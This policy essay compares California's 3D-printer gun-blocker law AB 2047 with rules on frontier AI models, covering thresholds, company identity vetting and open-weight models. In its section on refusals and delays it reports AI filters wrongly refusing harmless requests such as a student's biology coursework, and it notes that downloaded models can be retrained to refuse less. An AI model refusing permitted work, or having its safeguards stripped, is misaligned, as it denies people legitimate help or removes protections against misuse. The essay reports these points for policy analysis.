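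## California's 3D printer law and the standard it waits for

California passed its own printer law four months after New York. AB 2047, which the governor signed on 26 September 2026, bans the sale of 3D printers without gun-blocking software. The ban starts only if ASTM International, a private organisation that publishes technical standards, issues a standard for the blocking technology. The February version of the bill was much stricter, with state-certified software, a public list of printers, penalties of up to $25,000 and a new crime, none of which are in the final law.

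### How the bill changed

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democratic member of the State Assembly, introduced AB 2047 on 17 February, with Everytown as its sponsor. Their announcement called printed guns an escalating threat to public safety (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, *Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan and Everytown for Gun Safety Announce Legislation Requiring Safety Features*, 2026).

Supporters cited recent arrests, which the Senate Committee on Public Safety describes. A San Jose teenager had two printers and 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns in his bedroom. A Santa Rosa case is a weaker example. Police there seized three printers and 167 guns from one operation, but 150 of the guns had obliterated serial numbers. Printed guns have no serial numbers to remove, so most of the 167 probably came from factories.

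The bill's first version gave most of the work to the California Department of Justice, which would have written performance standards, certified detection software and published the list of printers. The department told legislators that it lacked the expertise to do this. According to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations, the department couldn't determine how it would implement the bill or what that would cost. Legislators then removed the scheme in stages, dropping certification in May, the criminal offense in early July, and the list and penalties in August.

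| | February | June | 17 August | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | State Department of Justice or another agency, by July 2027 | Department of Justice, by September 2028 | Department of Justice, after ASTM publishes a standard | The same, if ASTM's standard shows that blocking is feasible |
| Who vouches for the printer | State certifies the software, and makers attest that they installed it | Makers attest for themselves | Makers attest for themselves | The department may ask makers to attest |
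| Sales ban begins | March 2029 | December 2029 | No fixed date | One year after the department publishes its rules |
| Machines covered | 3D printers | 3D printers | 3D printers | 3D printers |
| Exempt | Printers for licensed gun makers, government gun-making and some industries | The same, plus prop studios and private sales of older printers | Nobody | Printers used only for entertainment props |
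| Crime of circumventing the blocker | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Civil penalty | Up to $25,000 | Up to $25,000 | None | None |

No version of the bill exempted schools, libraries or hobbyists. The industrial exemption covered only printers made for and sold exclusively to aerospace, biomedical, automotive and engineering companies or government contractors. It would not have helped an engineering firm that used ordinary desktop printers, because those are also sold to consumers. This may be why several aerospace companies opposed the bill.

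The official summaries don't always reflect these changes. A Senate analysis dated 18 August still described the list, the industrial exemptions and the $25,000 penalties, although the text printed the day before had none of them.

The Assembly's vote changed much less than the bill did. It passed the strict version 58–19 in May and accepted the final one 60–18 on 31 August, after the Senate had approved it earlier that day. LegiScan's *CA AB2047* (2026) gives the Senate vote as 29–10 in the official history but 30–10 in the list of roll calls.

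### Waiting for ASTM

AB 2047, as enacted, requires the Department of Justice to check by 1 July 2027, and every quarter after that, whether ASTM has published a standard for equipping printers with blocking technology. If ASTM has published one, and it demonstrates that the technology is feasible, the department has 24 months to issue its own guidance or regulations. The sales ban begins a year after that. If there is still no standard on 1 July 2029, the department no longer has to check.

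In June, the Senate Committee on Public Safety said it had heard that ASTM would not publish its standard until a few months before September 2028. On that schedule, if the department took all the time allowed, its rules would come out in about mid-2030 and the ban would start in mid-2031. If ASTM published just before the 2029 cut-off, the ban might not start until mid-2032. New York's ban could start earlier, in May 2029.

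A supporter would see this as a sensible sequence. ASTM already runs programmes on 3D printing, while the department had admitted that it lacked the expertise. The committee's staff had found no existing performance standard for gun-detection software, so any fixed date would have been a guess. Manufacturers also get a year's notice of what their printers must do.

A critic could reply that a private organisation could stop the law from taking effect by publishing its standard late. Some companies that take part in ASTM's work may prefer a delay, and the act has no rule on who takes part. If ASTM published in August 2029, a month after the cut-off, the department would have no duty to respond. The act says only that further checks are not required, so an attorney general might argue that the department could still make one, and a court might have to decide.

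The process could also stall over the feasibility condition. ASTM could publish a method for testing detectors without showing that any detector is good enough. The department would then have to decide whether the standard "demonstrates" feasibility, which is the kind of technical judgement it had said it could not make.

For now, the supporters' reading seems more likely, because ASTM apparently had a publication date in mind. But the standard would miss the cut-off if it were delayed by about a year, and technical committees often run late.

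The department can add to or replace ASTM's definitions and standards, and it must consult interested groups. Hobbyists who miss the discussions at ASTM would therefore have another chance to object.

### What the ban would cover

California's definition covers only machines that build an object in layers, so a school could still buy a computer-controlled mill without a blocker, which it couldn't do under New York's law.

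The list of forbidden objects is shorter too. California's blocker must check for guns, their finished and unfinished frames and receivers, and parts that turn a weapon into a machine gun. Unlike New York's law, which in effect names barrels as separate parts, the act doesn't list them. A student who prints tubes for a robot should therefore see fewer false alarms in California, unless the department widens the definitions.

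But the final text also lost a protection against false alarms. The June version required the state's standards to include acceptable rates for both missed gun parts and wrongly blocked designs. The enacted law requires only "minimum performance standards", so the department could set standards for catching guns and none for wrongly blocked designs.

The ban applies to anyone who sells a printer, offers it for sale or transfers it "for consideration" (in return for something of value). A makerspace could give its old printer to a school, but a parent who sold one online would break the law, even if the printer dated from 2024, because the final text dropped the June exemption for private sales of older machines. The department can create further exceptions that fit the law's purpose, and restoring this exemption would be easy to justify.

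The only printers the act itself exempts are those used "exclusively" to make props in the entertainment industry. A film student's printer wouldn't qualify if it also made coursework. Realistic prop guns are the lawful objects a detector is most likely to reject, but it's otherwise hard to see why a film studio needs an unblocked printer more than a university engineering department does.

The act itself sets no penalty for breaking the ban. California's general law against unlawful business practices might still let officials sue a shop, but someone selling a single used printer faces much less legal risk than under the June version.

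One part of the act helps researchers and doesn't depend on ASTM. California's earlier law on distributing gun files had no exception for universities. The new act protects anyone who shares such files "solely for the bona fide purpose" of developing and testing blocking technology, or of maintaining a library for that work. This protection removes most of the legal risk for a computer scientist who sends files to a colleague to test a detector, but it doesn't cover other research on printed guns, such as tracing a gun to the printer that made it.

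### The crime that legislators removed

Until July, the bill would have made it a misdemeanour to disable, uninstall or "otherwise circumvent" the blocking technology with intent to manufacture guns. It would also have punished people who sold or distributed modified versions of listed printers.

The February draft did not make clear whether people who passed on a modified printer had to know about the modification or intend any harm to be guilty of an offence. The Assembly Committee on Public Safety gave the example of someone who sells an old printer to a recycler for parts, unaware that it has been modified. That person could have faced the same penalty as someone who disabled the software to print ghost guns. Amendments then limited the offence to people who knowingly passed on a modified printer and intended to help someone make guns unlawfully.

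Staff of the Senate Committee on Public Safety still wondered whether any modification would count as circumvention. They concluded that hobbyists were unlikely to commit the offence by accident, because prosecutors would have to prove specific intent. For example, a student who disabled the blocker while replacing a printer's firmware to fix a fault would commit no crime, because the student did not do it in order to make a gun.

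Noisebridge, Sudo Room and Root Access, three hackerspaces (workshops run by their members), opposed the bill anyway. So did the Free Software Foundation and the Software Freedom Conservancy, which support software that anyone may study and change. According to the committee's analysis, 3D-printing advocates complained that the bill would criminalise open-source technology. Taken literally, this complaint was overstated, since the offence required intent to make guns or help someone else make them.

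Hobbyists had more reason to worry about the sales ban, which had no intent requirement. Under the June version, no one could sell a printer unless it had a blocker and was on the state's list. A one-off machine that a hobbyist designed and built would have no listed make and model. Volunteers who maintain free printer firmware may have no company behind them to sign an attestation. A hobbyist could modify a new printer without fear of prosecution but still risk a penalty of up to $25,000 for selling it without the blocker, even if the reason for the change was innocent.

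Also, a court decides intent after an investigation has begun. An innocent gun collector with a heavily modified printer might still have trouble convincing the police of their innocence.

The offence was removed from the bill on 2 July, two days after the committee voted to amend the text. Californians can therefore modify their own printers without committing a separate crime of circumvention, though printing a gun without a state manufacturing licence remains illegal. If the ban takes effect, owners of modified printers will still have to restore a compliant blocker before selling them.

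### Privacy and lock-in

Like Weinberg, a coalition of technology and civil rights groups doubted that printers could check designs themselves. The coalition told the Senate Committee on Public Safety that manufacturers would have to use cloud-based software and could then see everything their customers print, including medical devices and equipment for protests. The groups also feared that the state would later extend the blocker to other objects.

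The claim about the cloud is too strong, because the June version would have allowed the check to run in the printer's firmware or in the slicing program, which often runs on the owner's own computer. Columbia University's detectors were fast enough that an ordinary laptop could probably run the check and periodically download an updated list of gun designs. But the enacted law doesn't require local checking, and it doesn't limit what a manufacturer may do with the designs it receives. A manufacturer might prefer to run the check in the cloud, where it would be easier to update.

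The California Police Chiefs Association replied to critics that the bill would not restrict the many educational and creative uses of 3D printers. The bill isn't meant to restrict them, but that doesn't address the objection about privacy. The Department of Justice could address it by requiring manufacturers to check files on the customer's own equipment, or to delete them after checking.

The bill's text gave good reason to worry about lock-in. One of the printer designs it allowed would accept jobs only from a single slicing program, "which may be the manufacturer's proprietary software". A school with three brands of printer might then need three programs instead of one free program that works with them all. Manufacturers have locked their products before, as when TP-Link locked its routers in response to federal radio rules.

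Legislators made some effort to address this objection. Later versions required the department to consider designs compatible with open-source software, provided they were as hard for a skilled user to defeat as the locked ones. That condition would be difficult to meet, since open-source software is meant to be changed by its users. The final text has no list of designs, so ASTM and the department will have to decide whether to accept ones compatible with open-source software.

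Opponents might also challenge the bill in court. The Senate Judiciary Committee saw little risk from the Second Amendment, because the bill regulates the sale of machines, not guns. Its staff were less certain about free speech, since forcing companies to include particular software could count as compelled speech. They called it "a new step" to put a limiting device on a machine that makes much more than guns.

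### Schools and makers so far

The bill's supporters included Students Demand Action groups at Beverly Hills High School, UCLA, UC Davis and Chapman University, the teachers' union CFT, and the San Diego County School Board Association. The student groups' support is unsurprising, because Students Demand Action co-sponsored the bill. Support from the union and the school boards' association is more notable, because their members would have to deal with blocked print jobs, but it doesn't show how often a blocker would interrupt a lesson.

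Most predictions of harm came from the bill's opponents. The California Rifle & Pistol Association expected higher prices and less innovation by hobbyists, including in education. Much of its argument concerned certification, testing and the state's quarterly list, which the final law doesn't require. Companies that sell printers, such as Prusa and MatterHackers, also opposed the bill, but that doesn't mean they will leave the state.

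The ban isn't in force yet, so it can't have directly affected classrooms or hobbyists, and no one has documented any effect on them. A Californian teacher can still buy an ordinary 3D printer. The long wait gives researchers an unusual chance to collect figures before a rule begins. They could count the printer models on sale in California and neighbouring states, track schools' purchases, and run detectors on real classroom designs to see how many the detectors reject.

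Other states' recent laws mostly target the printed gun, as Colorado's does, or the design file, as Washington's does. These laws don't require scanning a student's harmless print jobs, but they also don't physically hinder someone willing to break the law. If more states choose blockers, the rules could converge, because California's department may use standards that another state has adopted. New York's working group could therefore influence what Californian schools can buy, but only if ASTM publishes in time.

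## How rules on capable AI models treat small developers, researchers and students

A student in California can train a small language model at home without telling the state or installing a safeguard. If the same student asks a leading company's model for help exploiting a security flaw, the company may refuse or ask for identification. Legislatures have mostly regulated who may build and release capable models, and so far their laws apply only to very large ones. AI companies mostly decide for themselves who may use a model's most dangerous abilities, and students and independent researchers are much more likely to run into the companies' restrictions than into the laws.

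### The fight over SB 1047

The American argument about small developers took shape in 2024 around SB 1047, a California bill by Senator Scott Wiener. It would have made developers of the largest models write safety plans, take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and be able to shut a model down. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, notes that the bill would also have put duties on auditors and on companies that supply computing power. The state laws that followed in California and New York regulate only developers.

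The bill's first version covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (FLOP), and any model likely to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. Opponents saw that the second test, which defined models by capability, would reach smaller developers as training became more efficient. Legislators removed that test and limited the bill to models that cost more than $100 million to train.

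Open-source developers worried instead about the duty to shut down models. Once a company publishes an open-weight model, anyone can download its trained parameters and change them, and the company can't switch those copies off. Amendments limited the duty to copies under the developer's control. They also settled who was responsible for a modified model. Someone who fine-tuned a model, meaning trained it further for a new purpose, would not count as its developer if they used less than $10 million worth of compute.

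The bill protected practically every student and hobbyist, but it left the original developer answerable for some of what other people did with the model. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in August 2024 that companies would respond by releasing fewer open models, which universities depend on because they can't afford to train their own. The bill's supporters could reply that developers were liable only for harms they had caused or materially enabled, and not for harms from information that was already easy to find. Academics were divided, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, supporting the bill.

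Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, so it is unknown whether companies would have withheld their models. He vetoed it less to protect amateurs than because he thought a law aimed at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

### California's SB 53

Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, a transparency law that leaves out most of what had alarmed SB 1047's opponents. It again uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A person who trains a general-purpose model with more compute than that is a "frontier developer", and one whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million is a "large frontier developer" (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws).

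Neither needs the state's permission to train or release a model. A smaller frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model that includes details such as the model's intended uses, any restrictions on its use, and a way to contact the company. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Large developers have most of the heavier duties. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their own models internally.

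Legislators added the revenue test to help start-ups. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee first proposed a threshold of $100 million to avoid overburdening smaller companies. According to the committee's later analysis, from September 2025, the threshold rose to $500 million and the bill lost its requirement for independent audits. The bill also lost a clause that would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a developer.

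SB 53 has no exemption for universities. Few need one, because few could afford to train a frontier model. But tuition, donations and hospital income take many big universities well past the law's $500 million annual revenue threshold, so one that did train a frontier model might count as a large developer alongside Google.

The definition of "deploy" helps outside researchers somewhat, because it excludes giving someone a model mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it. A company can therefore let an academic test an unreleased model without first publishing its report.

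The natural reading of the definition of a frontier developer leaves out a student who spends a few hundred dollars fine-tuning a downloaded frontier model. The compute counted for a frontier model includes later fine-tuning, but the definition also depends on how much compute "the person has used", and the student has personally used far less than 10^26 FLOP.

California's SB 53 also set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that will serve start-ups and researchers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). None of the laws on radios, chemicals or printers offered equipment. CalCompute's value depends on whether the state pays for enough machines and who gets time on them.

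### New York and Illinois

When Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, it defined covered models partly by their computing cost and included those made by distillation, according to the National Law Review. Distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one, so it can produce a capable model with relatively little compute. The legislature then passed an amendment, which the governor signed on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

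The amended act uses California's two thresholds. It no longer treats distilled models as frontier models, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. This change exempts both a student who distils a model for a class project and a company that distils a dangerous one.

Unlike California, New York exempts accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research, along with Empire AI, a computing consortium of the state's research institutions. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists both exemptions. Independent researchers can't use them because they require an institutional affiliation, a limit similar to the gunsmith licence requirement in the state's printer law. The difference is that the RAISE Act places no duties on someone working alone on a small AI model, so they don't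 need an exemption.

Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The act has the same two tiers of developer, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Large developers must also pay for an independent audit every year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* points out that the other two laws have no such requirement. Parts of the act take effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The firm considers the three laws a de facto national standard because a company that sells its models nationwide has to satisfy all of them.

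None of these laws is known to have stopped a student, hobbyist or small developer from training or publishing a model. This is weak evidence, because two of the three have yet to take effect. The laws' thresholds are a better reason to expect little direct harm.

### The European Union's lower thresholds

The EU AI Act covers much smaller models. It regulates providers of general-purpose AI models, and the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate text, speech, images or video. This test is only indicative, because a model above the threshold that does one narrow task doesn't count. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", and its provider must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

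Providers below the higher threshold must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A developer who releases the model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two duties but not the last two. To qualify, the developer must publish the parameters and information about the model's architecture and use, and under the guidelines can't charge for the model. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

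The act also excludes models developed and used solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing done before a model reaches the market. A doctoral student's experiment is therefore exempt as long as it remains an experiment. Publishing the model is harder to classify, because uploading it to a public website can count as placing it on the market. A student acting purely as a hobbyist could argue that the act covers only supply in the course of a commercial activity, though that can include supplying something for free. This argument would be much weaker for a spin-off company.

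Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens (fragments of text, typically a little shorter than a word) takes about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, so the limit for modifying that model is about 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. A student who fine-tuned it on 100 million tokens would use about 4.8 × 10^18 FLOP, or 1/50,000 of the limit.

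Someone who exceeds the threshold has a provider's duties only for the modification. The rule is generous to amateurs and easy to apply, but it measures effort rather than danger, and a short fine-tuning run can greatly change what a model will do.

### What a student's training run looks like next to the thresholds

A common rule of thumb estimates the compute for training a language model as 6 × parameters × tokens. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, then about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 1 billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens, therefore takes

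6 × 10^9 × (2 × 10^10) = 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

A training run of about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP is a substantial but affordable student project. If one data-centre chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $3 an hour, the run would take about 83 hours and cost about $250. The same chip would take nearly 8,000 years to reach 10^26 FLOP, so a developer would have to rent thousands of them.

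| Threshold | FLOP | Compared with the student's run | Chip rental at the assumed price |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guideline for a general-purpose model | 10^23 | About 800 times larger | About $210,000 |
| EU presumption of systemic risk | 10^25 | About 80,000 times larger | About $21 million |
| California, New York and Illinois | 10^26 | About 800,000 times larger | About $210 million |

The prices are illustrative and leave out salaries, data and failed runs, but they show why the same start-up could have duties in Europe and none in California. A small company or a well-funded university group can raise $210,000. Only a company with very large investors can spend $210 million on one run, and the cost of a short public report is trivial by comparison.

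### How a fixed threshold ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Researchers at Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months. Their range was roughly five to fourteen months. The table shows how much compute a developer would need, if this trend continued, to match a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today.

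| | Halving every 5 months | Every 8 months | Every 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| After two years | 3.6 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.0 × 10^25 |
| After four years | 1.3 × 10^23 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 9.3 × 10^24 |

On the middle estimate, a $210 million training run would cost a little over $3 million after four years, even if chips got no cheaper. A company could then build a model as capable as today's regulated ones and have no obligations under the three states' rules. After four years at the fastest estimated rate, such a model would barely count as a general-purpose model in Europe.

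The student's run would need about 20 halvings to catch up, which would take 13 years on the middle estimate, so these figures don't suggest that students will soon train such models at home. The trend is also unreliable that far ahead. A model with only 1 billion parameters may be too small to hold the necessary knowledge, however well it is trained. Researchers at MIT argued in 2025 that much of the measured progress appears only in very large training runs, which would leave small developers further behind than the average suggests.

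A fixed threshold can also become too broad as the leading companies spend more. Crowell & Moring cites projections that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, up from a handful when the firm wrote. Some of those will no longer be at the frontier, so a fixed threshold can burden ordinary models as well as miss dangerous ones.

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to take account of views from academics and the open-source community. The department must also consider whether developers can tell before training begins if the law will cover them, which matters most to those without lawyers. It can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to pass. The legislature accepted in its findings that models from smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic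 risks and that "additional legislation may be needed".

Testing what each model can do would track danger more closely than counting the operations used to train it, which is presumably why SB 1047's first version had a performance test. But small developers would have to pay for testing just to learn whether the law covered them. A compute threshold works better as a filter to decide who must test, provided someone keeps adjusting it.

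### Three proposals in Congress

Federal law has no equivalent of SB 53. By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three serious bills on frontier models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. The bills differ most in what a developer must do before release.

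Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, comes closest to a true licence. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would assess the model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Their comparison gives no compute or revenue threshold for an "advanced" model, and the effect on small developers depends almost entirely on that definition. If the threshold were 10^26 FLOP, the student with a $250 model could publish it freely. If it were based on performance, a small company with an unusually efficient method might have to wait for permission.

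The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before they are used or released. Developers would have to meet safety standards set by the government, which could also limit how fast a model's capabilities grow. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the announcement from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office, describes the targets as frontier models and frontier labs but gives no number to define them. Don Beyer, one of the bill's three sponsors, was still asking experts for comments on the text, so academics and open-source developers have a chance to influence the definition.

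Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least demanding of the three, but its coverage is the clearest. Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), which describes the July version, sets out three tiers:

| Tier | Who was in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone in interstate or foreign commerce who trains a model above 10^26 FLOP | A public report on each model, and incident reports |
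| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | A published risk plan, registration and a yearly audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Continuous assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

The bill measured spending over three years and included affiliates. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that about five companies fell in the top tier. It also praises the bottom tier for having no revenue test. An earlier draft relied on revenue alone, so a laboratory with rich investors but no revenue could have trained frontier models without any obligations to the government. California has a milder form of this gap, since such a laboratory would have to file basic reports but not publish a risk plan.

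The July bill would have let the regulator raise the thresholds but not lower them. This would have protected small developers from a regulator who wanted to expand its reach, and allowed for the growing number of models above 10^26. But the regulator could not have extended the rules to dangerous models that need less compute. The July bill would also have overridden state laws such as SB 53, whereas none of the current bills would override stronger state laws. If Trahan's revised bill keeps the July tiers, it will not apply to students, just as California's law does not.

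An older Senate bill, which Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would have had the Department of Energy test the most compute-intensive AI models. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, it would have forbidden developers to release such a model, including as open source, without taking part in the programme. This would have affected students indirectly by making them wait for the test results before they could download one.

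### Who may use the most dangerous abilities

The state laws on frontier models don't require users to hold a licence or show identification. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for reducing catastrophic risks and to follow it. Each company chooses which checks to include, but if its plan included identity checks, dropping them without notice could break the law, because the company must publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

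Leading developers usually start with automatic filters for dangerous requests, mainly about cyberattacks and biological weapons. But defenders looking for weaknesses in a company's network ask much the same questions as attackers, so companies have begun to relax the filters for people they have vetted. Companies revise their terms often, so the launch terms below illustrate the approach but may no longer apply.

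OpenAI started with a general identity check in April 2025. It asked developers who wanted to use some of its advanced models through its programming interface to verify their organisation with a government-issued identity document. Each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days, and OpenAI warned that not everyone would be eligible. Individual developers could apply, so an adult student with a passport from a supported country had a reasonable chance of being verified.

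In February 2026 OpenAI added a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Individuals could verify their identity to use its models for defensive security work with fewer interruptions, and companies could apply for whole teams. Security researchers who needed more permissive models could ask to join a separate, invitation-only tier. OpenAI still prohibited uses such as making malware or testing a system without its owner's permission. An independent researcher could therefore pass the identity check without an employer, but had no right to join the more permissive tier.

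Anthropic was more restrictive with Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at finding security flaws for general release. In April 2026, under an arrangement called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to about a dozen named partners, mostly large technology companies, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Volunteers who maintained open-source software, some of whom are hobbyists, could apply, but a student who was merely curious had no comparable way to get access. For a less capable model released that month, Anthropic invited security professionals to apply for verification so that its filters wouldn't block their legitimate work.

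The case for starting with those organisations is strong because they can repair flaws in software that millions of people use, and because giving more people access makes a leak or theft more likely. But this initially leaves out independent researchers, who also find many flaws, often in products that no large company is examining.

Access for biology has depended even more on belonging to an institution. In 2025 OpenAI described a special access programme for vetted customers in biodefence and the life sciences, and planned to consider their biosafety and security controls. A student working at home lacks the safety officer and written procedures that a university laboratory has, even if the project is harmless. Anthropic has run filters against biological-weapons requests on its strongest models since May 2025 and can exempt vetted users whose work would otherwise trigger the filters.

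| Person | Ordinary use of a leading model | Cyber access with fewer restrictions | Biology access with fewer restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher at a large company or laboratory | Yes | Usually through the employer | Possible if the institution passes vetting |
| University student | Yes, if old enough | An individual check, or through a supervisor | Realistically only through the university |
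| Independent researcher | Yes | An individual check, with the strongest tools by invitation | No clear route |
| School pupil | Depends on the company's age limit | Unlikely | Unlikely |

Age limits are a barrier that has little to do with danger. Anthropic's consumer terms have required users to be at least 18, while OpenAI has let teenagers aged 13 and over use ChatGPT with a parent's permission. A 15-year-old may therefore be unable to open an account with Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies.

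### Refusals and delays

Companies have published some figures on how often their filters refuse harmless requests. In January 2025 Anthropic reported that a new set of filters increased refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 more refusals per million requests. A year later it reported a refusal rate of about 0.05% for an improved system, or 500 per million, which is low enough that most people would never notice the filter.

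As with printers that check for gun parts, an average refusal rate doesn't show which users are affected most. A microbiology student might trigger a filter for biological weapons several times in an evening. To know how badly filters affect students, researchers would need refusal rates for biology coursework or beginners' security exercises. OpenAI acknowledged a similar problem when it launched its cyber programme, warning that its systems might misclassify some legitimate security work as misuse and send those requests to a less capable model.

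SB 53 gives companies no reason to be so strict about textbook material. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than an AI model. A company may still refuse a student's question about such material, because answering a request it should have refused could lead to a scandal or a lawsuit, while a student who is wrongly refused usually leaves without complaining. Online marketplaces made a similar choice when they banned all pill presses.

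There is much less evidence on the vetting itself. Developers have complained on OpenAI's public forum about failed identity checks, but these complaints can't show how common the failures are. No leading company is known to publish how many individuals apply for access, how many it rejects and how long the rest wait. Applicants also have no equivalent of the right to appeal that EU law guarantees to people refused a chemicals licence.

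Researchers who test models without permission risk losing their accounts. In March 2024 hundreds of people, many of them academics, signed an open letter asking AI companies for a "safe harbor" that would protect good-faith research from suspensions and lawsuits. The letter's best-known example concerned copyright. Midjourney, an image-generation company, had suspended the film artist Reid Southen after he showed that its model could reproduce frames from well-known films. The letter is good evidence that researchers were worried, but it doesn't show how many projects they abandoned. A company's own academic access scheme doesn't fully solve the problem, because the company still decides which researchers can test its models.

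### What open-weight models change

Vetting works only while the company keeps the model on its own computers. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without an account, an identity check or a record of their questions. They can also retrain it to refuse less. Filters that run outside the model apply only if the user installs them, and the developer can't suspend a user it doesn't know about.

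This mostly benefits students. They can study the model's internal workings, repeat someone else's experiment exactly and keep working after a company withdraws a product. A researcher can test a dangerous tendency without worrying that a company will close their account. Academics objected to SB 1047 mainly to protect these uses, which companies' hosted models support poorly.

Criminals have the same freedom. Once an open-weight model can do what a restricted model does, checking the identity of the restricted model's users protects the public much less. The checks still give defenders time to repair software or prepare for new threats, and they inconvenience attackers who lack the skill or hardware to run a large model themselves. But if attackers have moved to an open model, most of the people still going through the checks are honest.

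The remaining point of control is the developer, before release. SB 53 treats publishing a frontier model's weights as deployment, so the developer must publish its report, but the law does not stop the release. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement could stop it. Whoever decided on approval would have to be more careful with an open model, because its release couldn't be undone. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, for example, could make a company suspend a model on its own servers but couldn't retrieve copies from people's laptops.

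Liability might have a similar effect without a formal ban. The SAFE AI Act would hold developers responsible for unintended actions their models take against other people. If that covered modified copies, a company might decide that releasing weights was too risky. Critics of SB 1047 raised a similar objection. The sponsors could avoid much of the problem by stating when responsibility passes to the person who modified the model, as the amended SB 1047 and the EU guidelines do.

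Developers can also leave dangerous knowledge out of a model. In 2025 researchers from EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, and the UK AI Security Institute filtered material related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models still lacked this knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on such material, and the filtering hardly reduced their general performance. They could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt, and the experiment doesn't show that the method would work as well on much larger models.

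Filtering material out of a model's training data restricts students more narrowly than an identity check does. They can still download the model without asking anyone, inspect it and use it for nearly everything else. A student of infectious disease would lose more, since the filtered material may include papers they need. They would have to get that information from a library or from a company that vets its users.

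## What the cases share, where they differ and what carries over to AI

Someone who trains a small AI model at home in California faces fewer rules than someone who buys a strong acid in Britain or a capsule filler in Ohio. The table compares the regimes. "Not established" means there is no good public evidence either way.

| Case | Point of control | Definition | Amateur's route | Cost to the amateur | Enforcement targets | Evidence of chilling | Evidence of less harm |
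|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur radio, US | User | The act of transmitting | A test, at any age | $35 for ten years (soon $45), usually $15 for the exam, and study | Operators | The FCC accepts that requirements can deter; numbers not established | Not established |
| Chemistry sets, US | Maker and seller | Capability, with an exception for sets | Buy one | Duller sets | Suppliers, mainly over fireworks | Sets declined, for several reasons | Not established |
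| Laboratory glassware, Texas | Buyer until 2019, now mainly seller | Purpose on paper, capability in practice | Sign for it and describe the use | A written explanation, and records | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Precursors and poisons, Britain | Buyer, owner and seller | Capability, often above a set strength | A licence, after checks on record, health and need | £39.50 for up to three years | Not established | Home users' predictions | Not established |
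| Precursors, EU | Buyer and seller | Capability, above a set strength | A licence in some states, none in others | Varies by state | Not established | Official reports of products vanishing from shops | Fewer police cases in some states; a shop's report helped stop one attack |
| Pill presses, US | Seller or importer | Capability | Show identification, or file as an importer | Privacy; 15 days' notice for imports | Marketplaces and traffickers | Marketplaces banned sales; lost users uncounted | Fewer fake pills seized, cause unknown |
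| Gun kits, US | Seller | Capability, limited by the effort needed | A background check | Anonymity | Sellers carry the duties | Not established | Recoveries fell in California but rose nationally |
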